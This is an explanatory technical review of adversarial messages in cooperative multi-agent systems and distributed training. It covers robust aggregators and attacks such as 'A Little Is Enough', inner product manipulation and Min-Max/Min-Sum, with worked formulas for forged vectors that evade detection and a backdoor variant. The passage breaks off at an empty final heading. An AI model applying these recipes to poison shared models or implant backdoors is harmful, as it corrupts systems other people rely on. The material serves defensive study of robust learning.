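# Adversarial messages that stay within the spread of honest teammates' messages

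## What do teammates send, and how does a receiver combine it?

In a cooperative multi-agent system, robots, vehicles or programs work toward a shared goal. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation, so the agents exchange messages and act partly on what they receive. An attacker who controls one sender can therefore influence teammates whose own hardware and software are intact. Receivers can guard against crude forgeries with statistics that resist extreme values, such as the median. But honest agents' messages also differ a little because the agents see different things, so a receiver has no obvious reason to reject a forged message that deviates no more than an honest one might. How much an attacker can achieve within that limit depends first on what the agents send and how the receivers combine it.

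### What a message contains

In some teams, the designers decide what a message means. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) simulate five agents that search a square field for food. Each agent looks for its own kind of food and sees only a fifth of the field's width around it. When an agent finds another's food, it broadcasts the coordinates. In other teams, the agents learn what to send, and the message is a list of numbers (a learned embedding) with no meaning set in advance.

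These agents learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive a numerical reward, and adjust so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. An agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns its observations and the messages it has received into an action. Its communication policy is the rule that turns its observations into a message. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) models the team as N agents with separate observations and one shared reward r. Each agent tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

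In CommNet, an early design described in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), an agent sends its network's internal state, and the receiver feeds the average of its teammates' states into its own network. The training procedure can trace how each number in a message affected the receiver's choice, and it adjusts the sender's network to make its messages more useful to the receiver. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains senders in the same way, using corrections from the receivers' policies and from their critics, the networks that estimate future reward.

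Communication can improve performance greatly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues simulated cars crossing a junction on a 14 × 14 grid, where each car saw only the 3 × 3 cells around it. With the simplest network they tried, 20.6% of runs without communication had at least one collision, compared with 2.2% with CommNet. A receiver trained this way relies on its teammates for information it cannot observe, so it often cannot check what they send.

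### Four aggregators and five numbers

An aggregator is the rule a receiver uses to combine several messages into one vector. Not every team has one. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) reports that some receivers concatenate the messages and pass them to the policy network, while others average them or weight them by relevance. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are aggregators from distributed training, where many machines each compute a gradient (the direction in which to adjust a shared model) and a server combines the results. They also apply to messages, since a message is a vector too.

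Suppose five robots have to meet. Each one estimates where the meeting point lies along a single axis, sends that number to the others, and then combines all five estimates, including its own. Honest errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation σ of 1 metre. The true coordinate is 10.0 m, and the four honest robots send 9.1, 9.7, 10.2 and 11.0. The fifth robot measured 9.5, but an attacker controls its messages and sends 25.0 instead.

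The mean of n messages is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, here 13.0. A single forger can set it to any value. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. "Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may behave in any way. In this example the honest estimates add up to 40, so an attacker who wants the mean of the five messages to be 50 sends 5 × 50 − 40 = 210.

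The coordinate-wise median sorts the values of each coordinate separately and takes the middle one. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) define it in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* as gₖ = med{x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ} for coordinate k. Each robot sends one coordinate, and the median of the five values is 10.2.

To compute the trimmed mean, the receiver sorts the values in each coordinate, drops the b smallest and b largest, and averages the rest. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, write this as (u₍b+1₎ + … + u₍n−b₎)/(n − 2b), where u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎ are the sorted values. With b = 1, the receiver discards 9.1 and 25.0 and averages the other three values to get 10.3.

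Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, is a distance filter: it keeps the vector closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. Let f be the number of compromised senders that the receiver wants to withstand. Each message gets the score

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 messages xⱼ nearest to xᵢ,

and Krum returns the message with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, each message answers for its two nearest neighbours. The scores, in the order of the list, are 1.57, 0.61, 0.89, 2.33 and 415.04, so Krum returns 9.7. The restriction to near neighbours matters once there are two forgers. If the score ran over all messages, one forger could send something enormous to drag the overall average away, and the other could send that average and win. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which makes five the smallest team it covers against one compromised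 sender.

Published versions of Krum differ in how many vectors they discard when scoring each message. The original discards the f + 1 farthest vectors, while the variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards only f, so it would score each robot's estimate by its distances to three neighbours instead of two. On the same numbers, the variant returns 10.2, while the original returns 9.7. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026). MultiKrum averages the m messages with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it averages the four honest estimates and gets 10.0.

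| Aggregator | Fifth robot sends 9.5 m (its real estimate) | Fifth robot sends 25.0 m (forged) | Aggregate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.9 | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 9.7 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Krum, f = 1 (original version) | 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.2 |

The aggregate shift is the change that the forged message causes in the output. It is small but not zero for the three robust rules. The median moved because one value crossed from the lower half of the list to the upper half, and it would have moved by the same half metre whether the attacker sent 12 or 12,000. Robustness also reduces precision when everyone is honest. Over many repetitions, the mean of five honest estimates has a standard deviation of 0.45 m, compared with about 0.54 m for the median.

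When a message contains several numbers, the median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately, so their output may combine numbers from different senders and match no message that anyone sent. Krum instead returns one sender's entire message, and that sender may be the compromised one.

The error bound such a rule can guarantee depends on how much the honest vectors disagree. Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness by the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between the output and the honest average to the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from that average. They show that no aggregator can bring this ratio below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for five messages (n = 5) with one forged (f = 1). The square root of 1/3 is about 0.58, so in this case no rule can guarantee an error smaller than about 0.58 times the spread of the honest messages, measured as their root-mean-square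 distance from their average.

Some receivers instead multiply each message by an attention weight, which is smaller when the message looks unusual. In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) set this weight to the estimated probability that the sender is truthful, given what its neighbours report.

### What the attacker can change

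Sun and colleagues' threat model fits the problem with few changes. The team has finished training in a safe setting and now runs with fixed policies. An attacker controls fewer than half of the messages that reach a receiver and can give them any content. The receiver does not know which messages are compromised. The attacker cannot alter the receiver's observations, policy or aggregator. The contamination fraction ε is the share of the combined messages that comes from compromised senders, which is 1/5 in the five-robot example.

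The attacker might break into the sending agent or intercept the link between two agents. In both cases, the agent whose messages are forged can keep moving and working normally. Sun and colleagues regard this as an advantage over attacks that hijack an agent's actions, since teammates watching the agent see nothing odd.

It also matters whether every receiver gets the same false message. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) separates attacks on broadcast messages, which reach all agents, from attacks on the messages that one chosen victim receives. The robots in the example broadcast their messages, so if the compromised robot sends 11.2, all honest robots combine the same five numbers and, with a shared aggregator, get the same slightly wrong meeting point. If it could address its teammates one by one, it could send 11.2 to one and 8.8 to another so that they compute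 different meeting points, at the risk that the two compare what they received.

### Staying within the honest spread

The honest spread is how much honest messages differ from one another at one time step, measured by the standard deviation σ of each coordinate. For the robots, σ is 1 metre. A receiver that has to estimate σ from a few messages gets only a rough figure. For example, the four honest estimates above give 0.8 metres.

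An in-spread message is a forged message whose distance from the honest mean is ordinary for an honest message. The budget z is that distance in honest standard deviations, so an attacker pushing upward sends the honest mean plus zσ. With z = 1.2, the compromised robot sends 11.2. An honest robot errs by at least that much, in either direction, 23% of the time. The forged 25.0, at z = 15, is an outlier, a value that honest error would practically never produce. Replacing 25.0 with 11.2 leaves the median at 10.2 and the trimmed mean at 10.3.

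There is no sharp line between ordinary and unusual values. About 5% of honest values lie beyond z = 2 and 0.3% beyond z = 3, so a receiver who rejects everything past either cutoff also rejects that share of honest values. A long message can also be unusual as a whole even if each number in it is ordinary. Suppose messages have 64 independent coordinates, each with spread σ. Nearly all honest messages then lie between 6σ and 10σ from the honest mean. If a forger sets every coordinate 1.5σ from its mean, the message lies 12σ out, and a check on total distance would catch it. If the forger sets every coordinate 1σ from its mean, the distance is 8σ, which is typical of honest messages.

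Yin and colleagues noted in 2018 that forged vectors of moderate size are hard to detect and can still significantly damage training. The attack "A Little Is Enough" later turned this observation into a method.

Much of the work on adversarial examples uses a different limit, which requires the forged input to stay close to the original. Standen and colleagues apply it to messages by capping the straight-line distance between the altered message and the one the sender meant to transmit. Each limit can allow messages that the other forbids. The fifth robot's real estimate was 9.5. An attacker who may change it by at most half a metre can send anything from 9.0 to 10.0, whereas an attacker with budget z = 1.2 can send anything from 8.8 to 11.2, whatever the robot measured. If the robot had measured 12.3, the first attacker could send 12.8, which would lie 2.8 standard deviations from the mean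 and look suspicious.

For a receiver with an aggregator, distance from the other messages is a more useful measure than distance from the original message, which the receiver never sees. Sun and colleagues object to the small-perturbation limit for a different reason: replacing one word in a sentence can produce a large numerical change and still look natural. They therefore allow compromised messages to take any value, as do Yu and colleagues. An in-spread attacker gives up most of that freedom so that its messages resemble the rest of the team's.

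Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar attacker, which they call "Cautious". This attacker suspects that the team has some detector but does not know how it works, so it keeps its messages within the range of normal communication. That range can be much wider than the spread of honest messages at one moment. If the robots' meeting points vary from 0 to 100 m between missions, 25.0 is a normal message in general, and Mitchell and colleagues would class it as a plausible lie, meaning one that describes a situation the sender could have been in. But it is still an outlier on a day when the other four robots report values around 10.

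## How does the "A Little Is Enough" attack work?

The attack comes from distributed training, in which n machines, called workers, help a server improve a shared model. At the start of a round, the server sends every worker the model's current parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Each worker trains on its own part of the training data and returns a gradient or an updated copy of the parameters. The server combines the n returned vectors with an aggregator and starts the next round from the result. An attacker who controls m of the workers, or only their connections to the server, can replace what they return. These corrupted workers correspond to the compromised senders, and the server to the receiver.

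### The assumption that harm needs large changes

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) argued that all existing attacks and defences assumed that an attacker has to change at least some parameters by a large amount to do harm. This assumption had some basis, since training often works better with a little random noise. But random errors change direction from round to round and largely cancel, while an attacker can make errors add up by pushing the same parameters in the same direction every round. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) attributes the attack's success to this steady accumulation of small errors from workers that look honest.

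Most designers of aggregators did think about attackers this way, though "every existing defence" was too sweeping, since Yin and colleagues had already warned about forged vectors of moderate size. Bulyan, the strongest aggregator of the time, is an example. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) introduced it in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* to fix a weakness in earlier rules such as Krum. In a vector with a million coordinates, an attacker can make a large change to one of them and barely alter the vector's distance from the others. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to collect n − 2m candidate vectors. Then, for each coordinate, it averages the n − 4m candidate values nearest the median. The first stage removes vectors that are far away as a whole, and the second removes large changes to single coordinates, but neither is designed to catch a vector that is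 slightly wrong in every coordinate.

### Computing the forged vector

The version that Baruch and colleagues first circulated, as a preprint, has four steps.

1. For each parameter j, compute the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the values that the corrupted workers obtained by training honestly on their own data.
2. Count the honest workers that the attacker needs on its side for a majority: s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m, where the brackets mean rounding down.
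3. In a table of the normal distribution, find the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n. Here Φ(z) is the share of values that lie below the point z standard deviations above the mean.
4. Have every corrupted worker send μⱼ + zσⱼ for every parameter j.

Because of the first step, the attacker doesn't need to see any honest worker's vector. If all workers draw their data from the same source, the results the corrupted workers compute honestly are a sample of what the other workers send. This sample gives only rough estimates. With 12 corrupted workers and normally distributed values, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.3σ and the estimated σ by about a fifth.

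Steps two and three aim to make the forged value the median. Suppose the attacker controls 24 of 50 workers. A majority is 26, so s = 2. If two honest workers report values above the forged one, the sorted list has 24 honest values at the bottom, then the 24 identical forged values, then the two high honest ones. The forged values fill the 25th and 26th places, so the median is the forged value. The trimmed mean with b = 24 gives the same result because it drops 24 values from each end and averages the two that remain, both forged.

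The attacker therefore wants the highest value that about two honest workers will still exceed. The preprint's formula gives (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which corresponds to z = 1.75 in the table.

The attacker raises every parameter without working out which direction would hurt the model. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, the attacker could equally lower every one. *FedSECA* (2024), which tests the attack against a newer aggregator, subtracts zσ instead of adding it. The attacker also doesn't need to know which aggregator the server uses. Baruch and colleagues designed the vector to beat the trimmed mean and found by experiment that Krum tended to select it too, partly because the forged messages are identical and so lie at distance zero from one another. They expected Bulyan to fail as well, since it is built from these two rules.

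### Two formulas for the budget

The fraction in step three has a second version. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer writes the condition as Φ(z) ≤ (n − m − s)/(n − m). For 24 corrupted workers among 50, this fraction is 24/26, or 0.923, which gives a budget of about 1.43 instead of 1.75. The reviewer criticised how the maximisation was written but did not discuss the fraction, which suggests that the submitted paper already contained this version of the fraction.

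The preprint's fraction divides by all 50 workers, as if all 50 values came from the normal distribution. But 24 of them are forgeries placed at a single point, so only the 26 honest workers can land above it. On average, about one of them does (4% of 26), but the attacker needs two. The reviewer's fraction divides by the 26 honest workers instead, which makes the expected number above the forged value exactly two.

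Baruch and colleagues write that enough honest workers will exceed the forged value "with high probability". But if the 26 honest values are independent and normal, at least two of them exceed 1.75σ in only 28% of coordinates. At 1.43σ the figure is 60%, which is not high either. The attack still works when fewer than two honest workers exceed the forged value, because the largest honest values below it then help to set the median, which ends up far above the honest mean. The formula is best treated as a rule of thumb for how far to shift the forged value, and the reviewer's version is sounder.

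If the corrupted workers stay two short of a majority, the attacker's budget increases with group size under both versions, because a larger honest group is more likely to contain a few extreme values. With 49 corrupted workers among 100, the budgets are 2.05 and 1.76. In a very small group, the attacker may have a budget under one version and none under the other.

### What the experiments found

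Baruch and colleagues divided the training data among 51 workers and let the attacker control up to 12, the most that Bulyan is designed to withstand out of 51. They trained two image classifiers. A small network with almost 80,000 parameters recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. A larger one with about a million parameters sorted photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes and reached 59.6% without an attack. All accuracy figures are the best that a model reached at any point in training, so they, if anything, understate the harm.

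"A Little Is Enough" first measured how much a shift matters when no unshifted values dilute it. Every worker, not just the corrupted ones, shifted every parameter by z standard deviations, and the server took the plain average.

| Shift applied by all workers | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

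Shifting the malicious gradients by half a standard deviation cut the CIFAR10 model's accuracy by more than half. Baruch and colleagues expected the attack to do more damage on this harder task because gradients vary more between workers, which makes the standard deviation σ larger. The attacker shifts the gradients by z times σ, so the same z produces a larger absolute change.

In the main MNIST test, 12 of the 51 workers sent forged vectors with z = 1.5. Plain averaging did best, followed by the trimmed mean, Bulyan and then Krum. The order was the same in the main CIFAR10 test, where 20% of the workers attacked with z = 1.

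| Aggregator | Loss of accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy that remains (from 59.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The losses have to be relative, since an accuracy of 59.6% cannot fall by 66 percentage points, and the last column follows from that.

Averaging did best because it dilutes the forgeries. If a fifth of the workers shift a parameter by 1σ, the average moves by 0.2σ. In the MNIST test, 24% of the workers shifted it by 1.5σ, which moves the average by 0.36σ. Krum returns a single worker's vector, so whenever it picks a forged one, the model takes the full shift. On CIFAR10, accuracy was about 20% with Krum and 20.9% when every worker was shifted by 1σ, which is roughly what one would expect if Krum chose a forged vector in nearly every round. With Bulyan, the attack did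 about as much damage as shifting every worker by 0.5σ.

The attack degraded Bulyan more than the trimmed mean because Bulyan's first stage can increase the proportion of forged vectors. With 51 workers, 12 of them corrupted, this stage keeps 27 vectors. If all 12 forged vectors are among them, the attacker's share rises from 24% to 44% (Baruch and colleagues put it at up to 48%). The second stage then averages only the three values nearest the median for each coordinate.

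Plain averaging is still not a safe choice. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know whether the server uses averaging or a robust rule can prepare for both. One corrupted worker sends an enormous vector, which ruins a plain average but is discarded by a robust rule, while the other corrupted workers send the small forgeries.

Krum was also vulnerable to much smaller groups of attackers. With z = 1 and only 5% of the workers corrupted (two or three of 51), the CIFAR10 model lost 33% of its accuracy under Krum.

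In a variant of the attack, the attacker plants a backdoor by training the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a bright square in the corner of an image, while keeping each parameter within zσ of its mean. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted and z = 0.2, the MNIST models trained with the three robust rules gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of images with the square. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

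### The tests went beyond the formula's budget

Baruch and colleagues chose z = 1.5 for the MNIST test by taking the 1.75 from their example with 24 corrupted workers among 50 and reducing it a little to allow for errors in estimating μ and σ. They did not apply the formula to the test's own 12 corrupted workers among 51. An attacker with 12 workers is much further from a majority and needs 14 honest workers above the forged value, which is likely only if that value is close to the mean.

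| Corrupted workers | Honest workers needed (s) | Budget, preprint's formula | Budget, reviewer's formula | z in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 (worked example) | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | none |
| 12 of 51 (MNIST) | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 10 of 51 (CIFAR10) | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 12 of 51 (backdoor) | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

Only the backdoor tests stayed within the budget. Baruch and colleagues partly justify exceeding it for Bulyan by arguing that the attacker's share of the second-stage candidates is what matters. For 12 forged vectors among 27 candidates, the preprint's formula gives 1.45, close to the value they used, although the reviewer's formula gives 1.11. That argument does not extend to the trimmed mean applied to all 51 workers. At z = 1.5, two or three of the 39 honest workers would lie above the forged value in a typical coordinate, far fewer than the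 14 the attacker needs to control the median.

The trimmed mean nevertheless lost accuracy in both tests. The forged values all sit on the same side, so they shift the middle of the list toward them even when none of them is in the middle. The damage to the trimmed mean is an experimental result that the formula does not explain. Evidently, an attacker can do harm without making a forged value the median.

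Exceeding the budget also makes the forgeries easier to spot. No single number in the forged vector looks strange, because about 7% of honest values lie more than 1.5σ above the mean. But the vector as a whole looks strange, like the 64-number message with every coordinate 1.5σ from its mean. If the coordinates vary independently, a server that checked total distance could pick out all 12 forgeries. That check would fail at z = 1, the value used in the CIFAR10 test. The CIFAR10 test is therefore the better evidence that vectors within the honest spread can do serious harm, though CIFAR10 is also the task where small shifts hurt most.

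### What the reviewers objected to

The NeurIPS reviewers liked the idea but found the analysis thin. The first reviewer, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the paper's main message was a tautology, because defences naturally stop working when the hypothesis they rest on does not hold. Robust statistics need honest workers to agree reasonably well, and this reviewer wanted to know exactly when they disagree too much. According to the abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack works if the variance between the workers' gradients "is high enough", and Baruch and colleagues report that it is, even on MNIST. The reviewer complained that the paper mentioned this question in its abstract and then did little with it.

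Another reviewer wanted a theory of when the attack breaks a given defence. They also thought that tests on three models and small datasets, with one fixed arrangement of workers, were far too little to validate an attack. They added that the paper had overlooked DRACO, a defence in which several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can compare answers that should be identical. DRACO makes no assumption about what forged vectors look like, and because honest answers should match, they leave no spread for an attacker to hide in.

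A third objection was that the evaluation left unclear whether the 12 corrupted workers had estimated μ and σ from their own data or from everyone's. If they had used everyone's, the reviewer wrote, nothing in the paper would support the claim that the attacker needs no inside knowledge. This is also unclear in the preprint, which describes estimating from the corrupted workers' data as part of the method but doesn't confirm that the experiments were done that way. The summary of the reviewers' discussion, also published by NeurIPS, describes the attack as strong and includes a request for a clearer threat model, since some of the defeated rules might still be robust in the setting for which their designers proposed them.

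### Later tests against newer aggregators

The 2019 results came from small networks and early aggregators, but the attack, usually abbreviated ALIE, has become a standard test for new defences. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) called it the hardest attack proposed up to then and reported a method that matched the accuracy of training on honest workers alone, with 91.7% on CIFAR10 and 68.0% on the harder CIFAR100. The method compares what workers have sent over many rounds. This exposes the attack because the steady push that makes it harmful adds up over time. By the hundredth round, honest workers' accumulated vectors were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while every corrupted worker's vector was at least 12.5 from every honest worker's.

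Later papers often choose z by hand. *FedSECA* deals with training among a small number of institutions, where calculating z from the number of participants, as is usual, produced an ineffective attack. It instead set z slightly above 1, based on how much damage the attack did to a server without a defence. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) used z = 1.5 with 30% of the workers corrupted. The preprint's formula gives less than 0.85 for that share, however many workers there are. The attacker in this test also knew the mean and standard deviation across all workers, which is more than Baruch and colleagues assume. On MNIST, the trimmed mean and Krum lost considerable accuracy after the early rounds, but the proposed method, RDGD, did not.

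Researchers still use the attack as a benchmark. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) includes it among the attacks on a rule that learns how much weight to give each participant, with up to 40% of participants malicious. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) tests it on a different task, in which participants jointly train a model that outputs intervals meant to contain the true answer a stated share of the time. The attack degraded several robust rules, Krum and MultiKrum in particular. In the proposed method, PRISM-FCP, participants share only 20% of the model's coordinates in each round, and the intervals contained the true answer at close to the stated rate.

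According to the paper on the 2026 test, an existing method, Rob-FCP, may be the better choice against this attack when bandwidth is plentiful. The paper includes no claim of protection against an attacker who adapts fully to the defence. The 2019 attack doesn't adapt in that way. It computes one vector to use against every aggregator and keeps z fixed throughout training.

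## How else can a forged vector be kept within the honest spread?

Other attacks on distributed training use the honest vectors to choose the size of the change, its direction or both. "A Little Is Enough" instead limits the size based on the number of workers and pushes every parameter the same way.

### Reversing the honest mean

In training, the server moves the model a small step against a, the combined gradient that the aggregator outputs. If g is the true gradient, the step lowers the model's error only if the inner product ⟨g, a⟩ = g₁a₁ + … + g_d a_d is positive. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) attack this condition with a method they call inner product manipulation. Every corrupted worker sends −c·x̄, where x̄ is the mean of the honest gradients and c is a positive number, often small.

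The robust aggregators of the time came with a guarantee that the output stays within some distance B of the true gradient g, but this doesn't fix the output's direction. In the worst case, the error has length B and points directly opposite g, so the inner product of the output and g is ‖g‖(‖g‖ − B), which is negative when B exceeds ‖g‖. As training converges, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in its estimates remains, so the guarantee becomes less useful.

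Xie and colleagues illustrate this with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two forged ones, −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest mean of 0.1 but has the wrong sign. The forged values don't have to be such extreme outliers. Two forged values of −0.11 give the same median and lie about one standard deviation from the honest mean.

Whether −c·x̄ falls within the honest spread depends on how large the mean is compared with the noise. In coordinate k, the forged value lies (1 + c)|x̄ₖ|/σₖ standard deviations from the mean. With c = 0.1, it stays within a limit of one standard deviation if the mean is smaller than about 0.9σ. Reducing c helps only up to a point, because the forged value must still have the opposite sign from the mean, so it stands out whenever honest workers agree on a large gradient.

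Krum is vulnerable to small values of c. Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier with 25 workers, 11 of them corrupted. Training under Krum failed when c was small and even at c = 1, but Krum withstood the attack at c = 10. As in "A Little Is Enough", the forged vectors are identical, which lowers their scores. Of the 12 neighbours that count towards a forged vector's score, ten are copies at distance zero, whereas an honest vector usually has 12 non-zero distances. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but they scaled it to a large length, which Krum rejects.

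At c = 0.1, the theorem behind the attack requires more than 884 honest workers, while the experiment had 14. Xie and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the attack may work with fewer workers. With 12 of 25 workers corrupted, the median failed for positive c, and it stopped making progress even at c = 0, when the forged vectors were all zeros.

These contamination fractions, 44% and 48%, are close to the most any aggregator could tolerate. Plain averaging would have worked better against the small forgeries. With 11 of 25 workers sending −0.1·x̄, the average is still about 0.52·x̄, which is roughly half the correct length but in the right direction. Xie and colleagues also let the attacker see every honest gradient, though it could instead estimate the mean as in "A Little Is Enough".

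### Stretching the forgery as far as honest distances allow

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, work with federated learning, a form of distributed training in which each participant, or client, keeps its data private. Their forged vector is m = x̄ + γp. The attacker fixes a direction p and then searches for the largest multiplier γ that satisfies a limit on distance. They propose two limits:

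- Min-Max: the distance from m to the farthest honest vector may not exceed the largest distance between any two honest vectors.
- Min-Sum: the sum of squared distances from m to all honest vectors may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest vector.

For p they try three directions: the reversed mean scaled to length one, the negative of each coordinate's standard deviation, and the negative of each coordinate's sign. Using the reversed mean gives inner product manipulation, with c chosen by the distance limit. Using the standard deviations gives the formula of "A Little Is Enough", with z chosen differently.

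How large a z does Min-Max allow? Suppose the vectors have d independent coordinates, each with standard deviation σ, and d is large. Two honest vectors differ in each coordinate with variance 2σ², so their squared distance is close to 2dσ². A forged vector at distance D from the honest mean has a squared distance of about dσ² + D² from each honest vector. Min-Max therefore requires

dσ² + D² ≤ 2dσ², or D ≤ σ√d.

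If the shift is spread evenly over the coordinates, each one moves by one σ, which gives a total distance of 8σ for the 64-number message discussed earlier. One σ per coordinate is two to four times the shift that the formulas for "A Little Is Enough" allow an attacker with 10 of 51 workers.

Min-Sum allows the forged vector to be as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest vector, but no farther. This is because, for any vector, the sum of squared distances to the h honest vectors equals h times its squared distance from their mean, plus a constant. In high dimensions with independent coordinates, the maximum distance is again about σ√d.

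Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter limit, which it is when honest vectors differ mainly along a few directions and the forgery moves along another. If half the honest vectors lie at −1 on a line and half at +1, a forgery that moves at right angles to the line can go 1.73 from the mean under Min-Max but only 1 under Min-Sum. In one dimension, Min-Max lets the forgery go exactly as far as the most extreme honest value on its side. With the four honest robots that sent 9.1, 9.7, 10.2 and 11.0, the forgery could go up to 11.0 or down to 9.1.

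Both limits apply to the vector as a whole, so an attacker could put the entire 8σ into one of the 64 numbers without exceeding them. A check on single coordinates would catch that. The attacker can avoid this by shifting every coordinate by the same multiple of its own standard deviation.

In the main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious. The losses below are for CIFAR10 with 50 clients. In these runs, the attacker knew neither the aggregator nor the honest clients' vectors, and estimated the statistics of those vectors from its own ten clients.

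| Aggregator | Accuracy without attack | Loss, "A Little Is Enough" | Loss, Min-Max | Loss, Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 points | 13.7 points | 30.2 points |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 19.7 points | 31.7 points | 30.4 points |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 points | 40.6 points | 41.1 points |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 points | 38.7 points | 27.9 points |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5% | 19.7 points | 34.1 points | 39.5 points |

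Seeing the honest clients' vectors helped the attacker little in most of these cases, but knowing the aggregator could help more. An attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tailored to Krum lowered accuracy by 43.1 points. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) had already computed forgeries for particular aggregators. It treats an attacker who sees every client's data and model as an upper bound on the threat, because such knowledge is rare in practice.

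The direction of the push matters a great deal. On MNIST with Krum, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 24.1 points when it pushed along the signs, but raised it by 4.7 points when it pushed along the reversed mean. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest that the attacker test directions on a small simulated system of its own clients and use the one that does the most harm.

The attacks also failed in some cases. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client is a different writer, Min-Max lowered Krum's accuracy by only 1.1 points and Min-Sum by 8.0. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest clients differ so much on this task that the limits allow forgeries far from everyone, which Krum easily discards. A vector can satisfy a limit set by the two most distant honest clients and still be farther from its neighbours than most honest vectors are. On the same task, Min-Max lowered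 MultiKrum's accuracy by 79.5 points, from 86.6.

### The dispute over Min-Max

Mármol Campos, Gonzalez-Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *FedRDF*, call Min-Max highly effective and use it as the hard test for their own aggregator. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, found instead that Min-Max did little harm on two tasks, customer purchases (Purchase-100) and handwritten characters (EMNIST), even though the server simply averaged the updates. In these experiments, each client trained for five passes over its data before reporting, which they consider more realistic than reporting a single gradient.

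Their explanation is that when the attack uses the reversed mean as its direction, the forged update is −λ times the honest mean, where λ = γ/‖x̄‖ − 1. On the purchase data, λ moved between −1 and 2 during training. At λ = −1, the forgery equals the honest mean and does no harm. When a fifth of the clients are malicious, the average update is (0.8 − 0.2λ)·x̄, so at λ = 2 the model still moves in the right direction at 40% of its normal pace. It stalls only at λ = 4. In a separate test on the same data, Zheng and colleagues found that λ had to exceed 2 for the attack to work.

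The objection is sound for the reversed mean, which is the only direction the algebra covers. Min-Max can push a forged vector only as far as honest clients disagree, so if they agree on a large update, the push is too short to cancel it. Several passes over the data probably average out some of the noise that makes honest updates differ. But Shejwalkar and Houmansadr got their CIFAR10 results mostly by pushing along the standard deviations.

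Newer tests found that Min-Max can do harm even when the server uses no defence. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) ran it against plain averaging in eight settings and reported losses of 7.6 to 41.9 points. The largest loss was on EMNIST, one of the two tasks on which Zheng and colleagues saw almost none. However, the two tests differ in more than one respect. The EMNIST system in *XFED* had 50,000 clients, of which the server picked 500 per round, and the paper describes a client's update as a single gradient step. Its Min-Max figures also need some caution, because in two of the eight settings the losses under averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum are identical to two decimals, which is very unlikely in independent runs.

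### Attackers who do not coordinate

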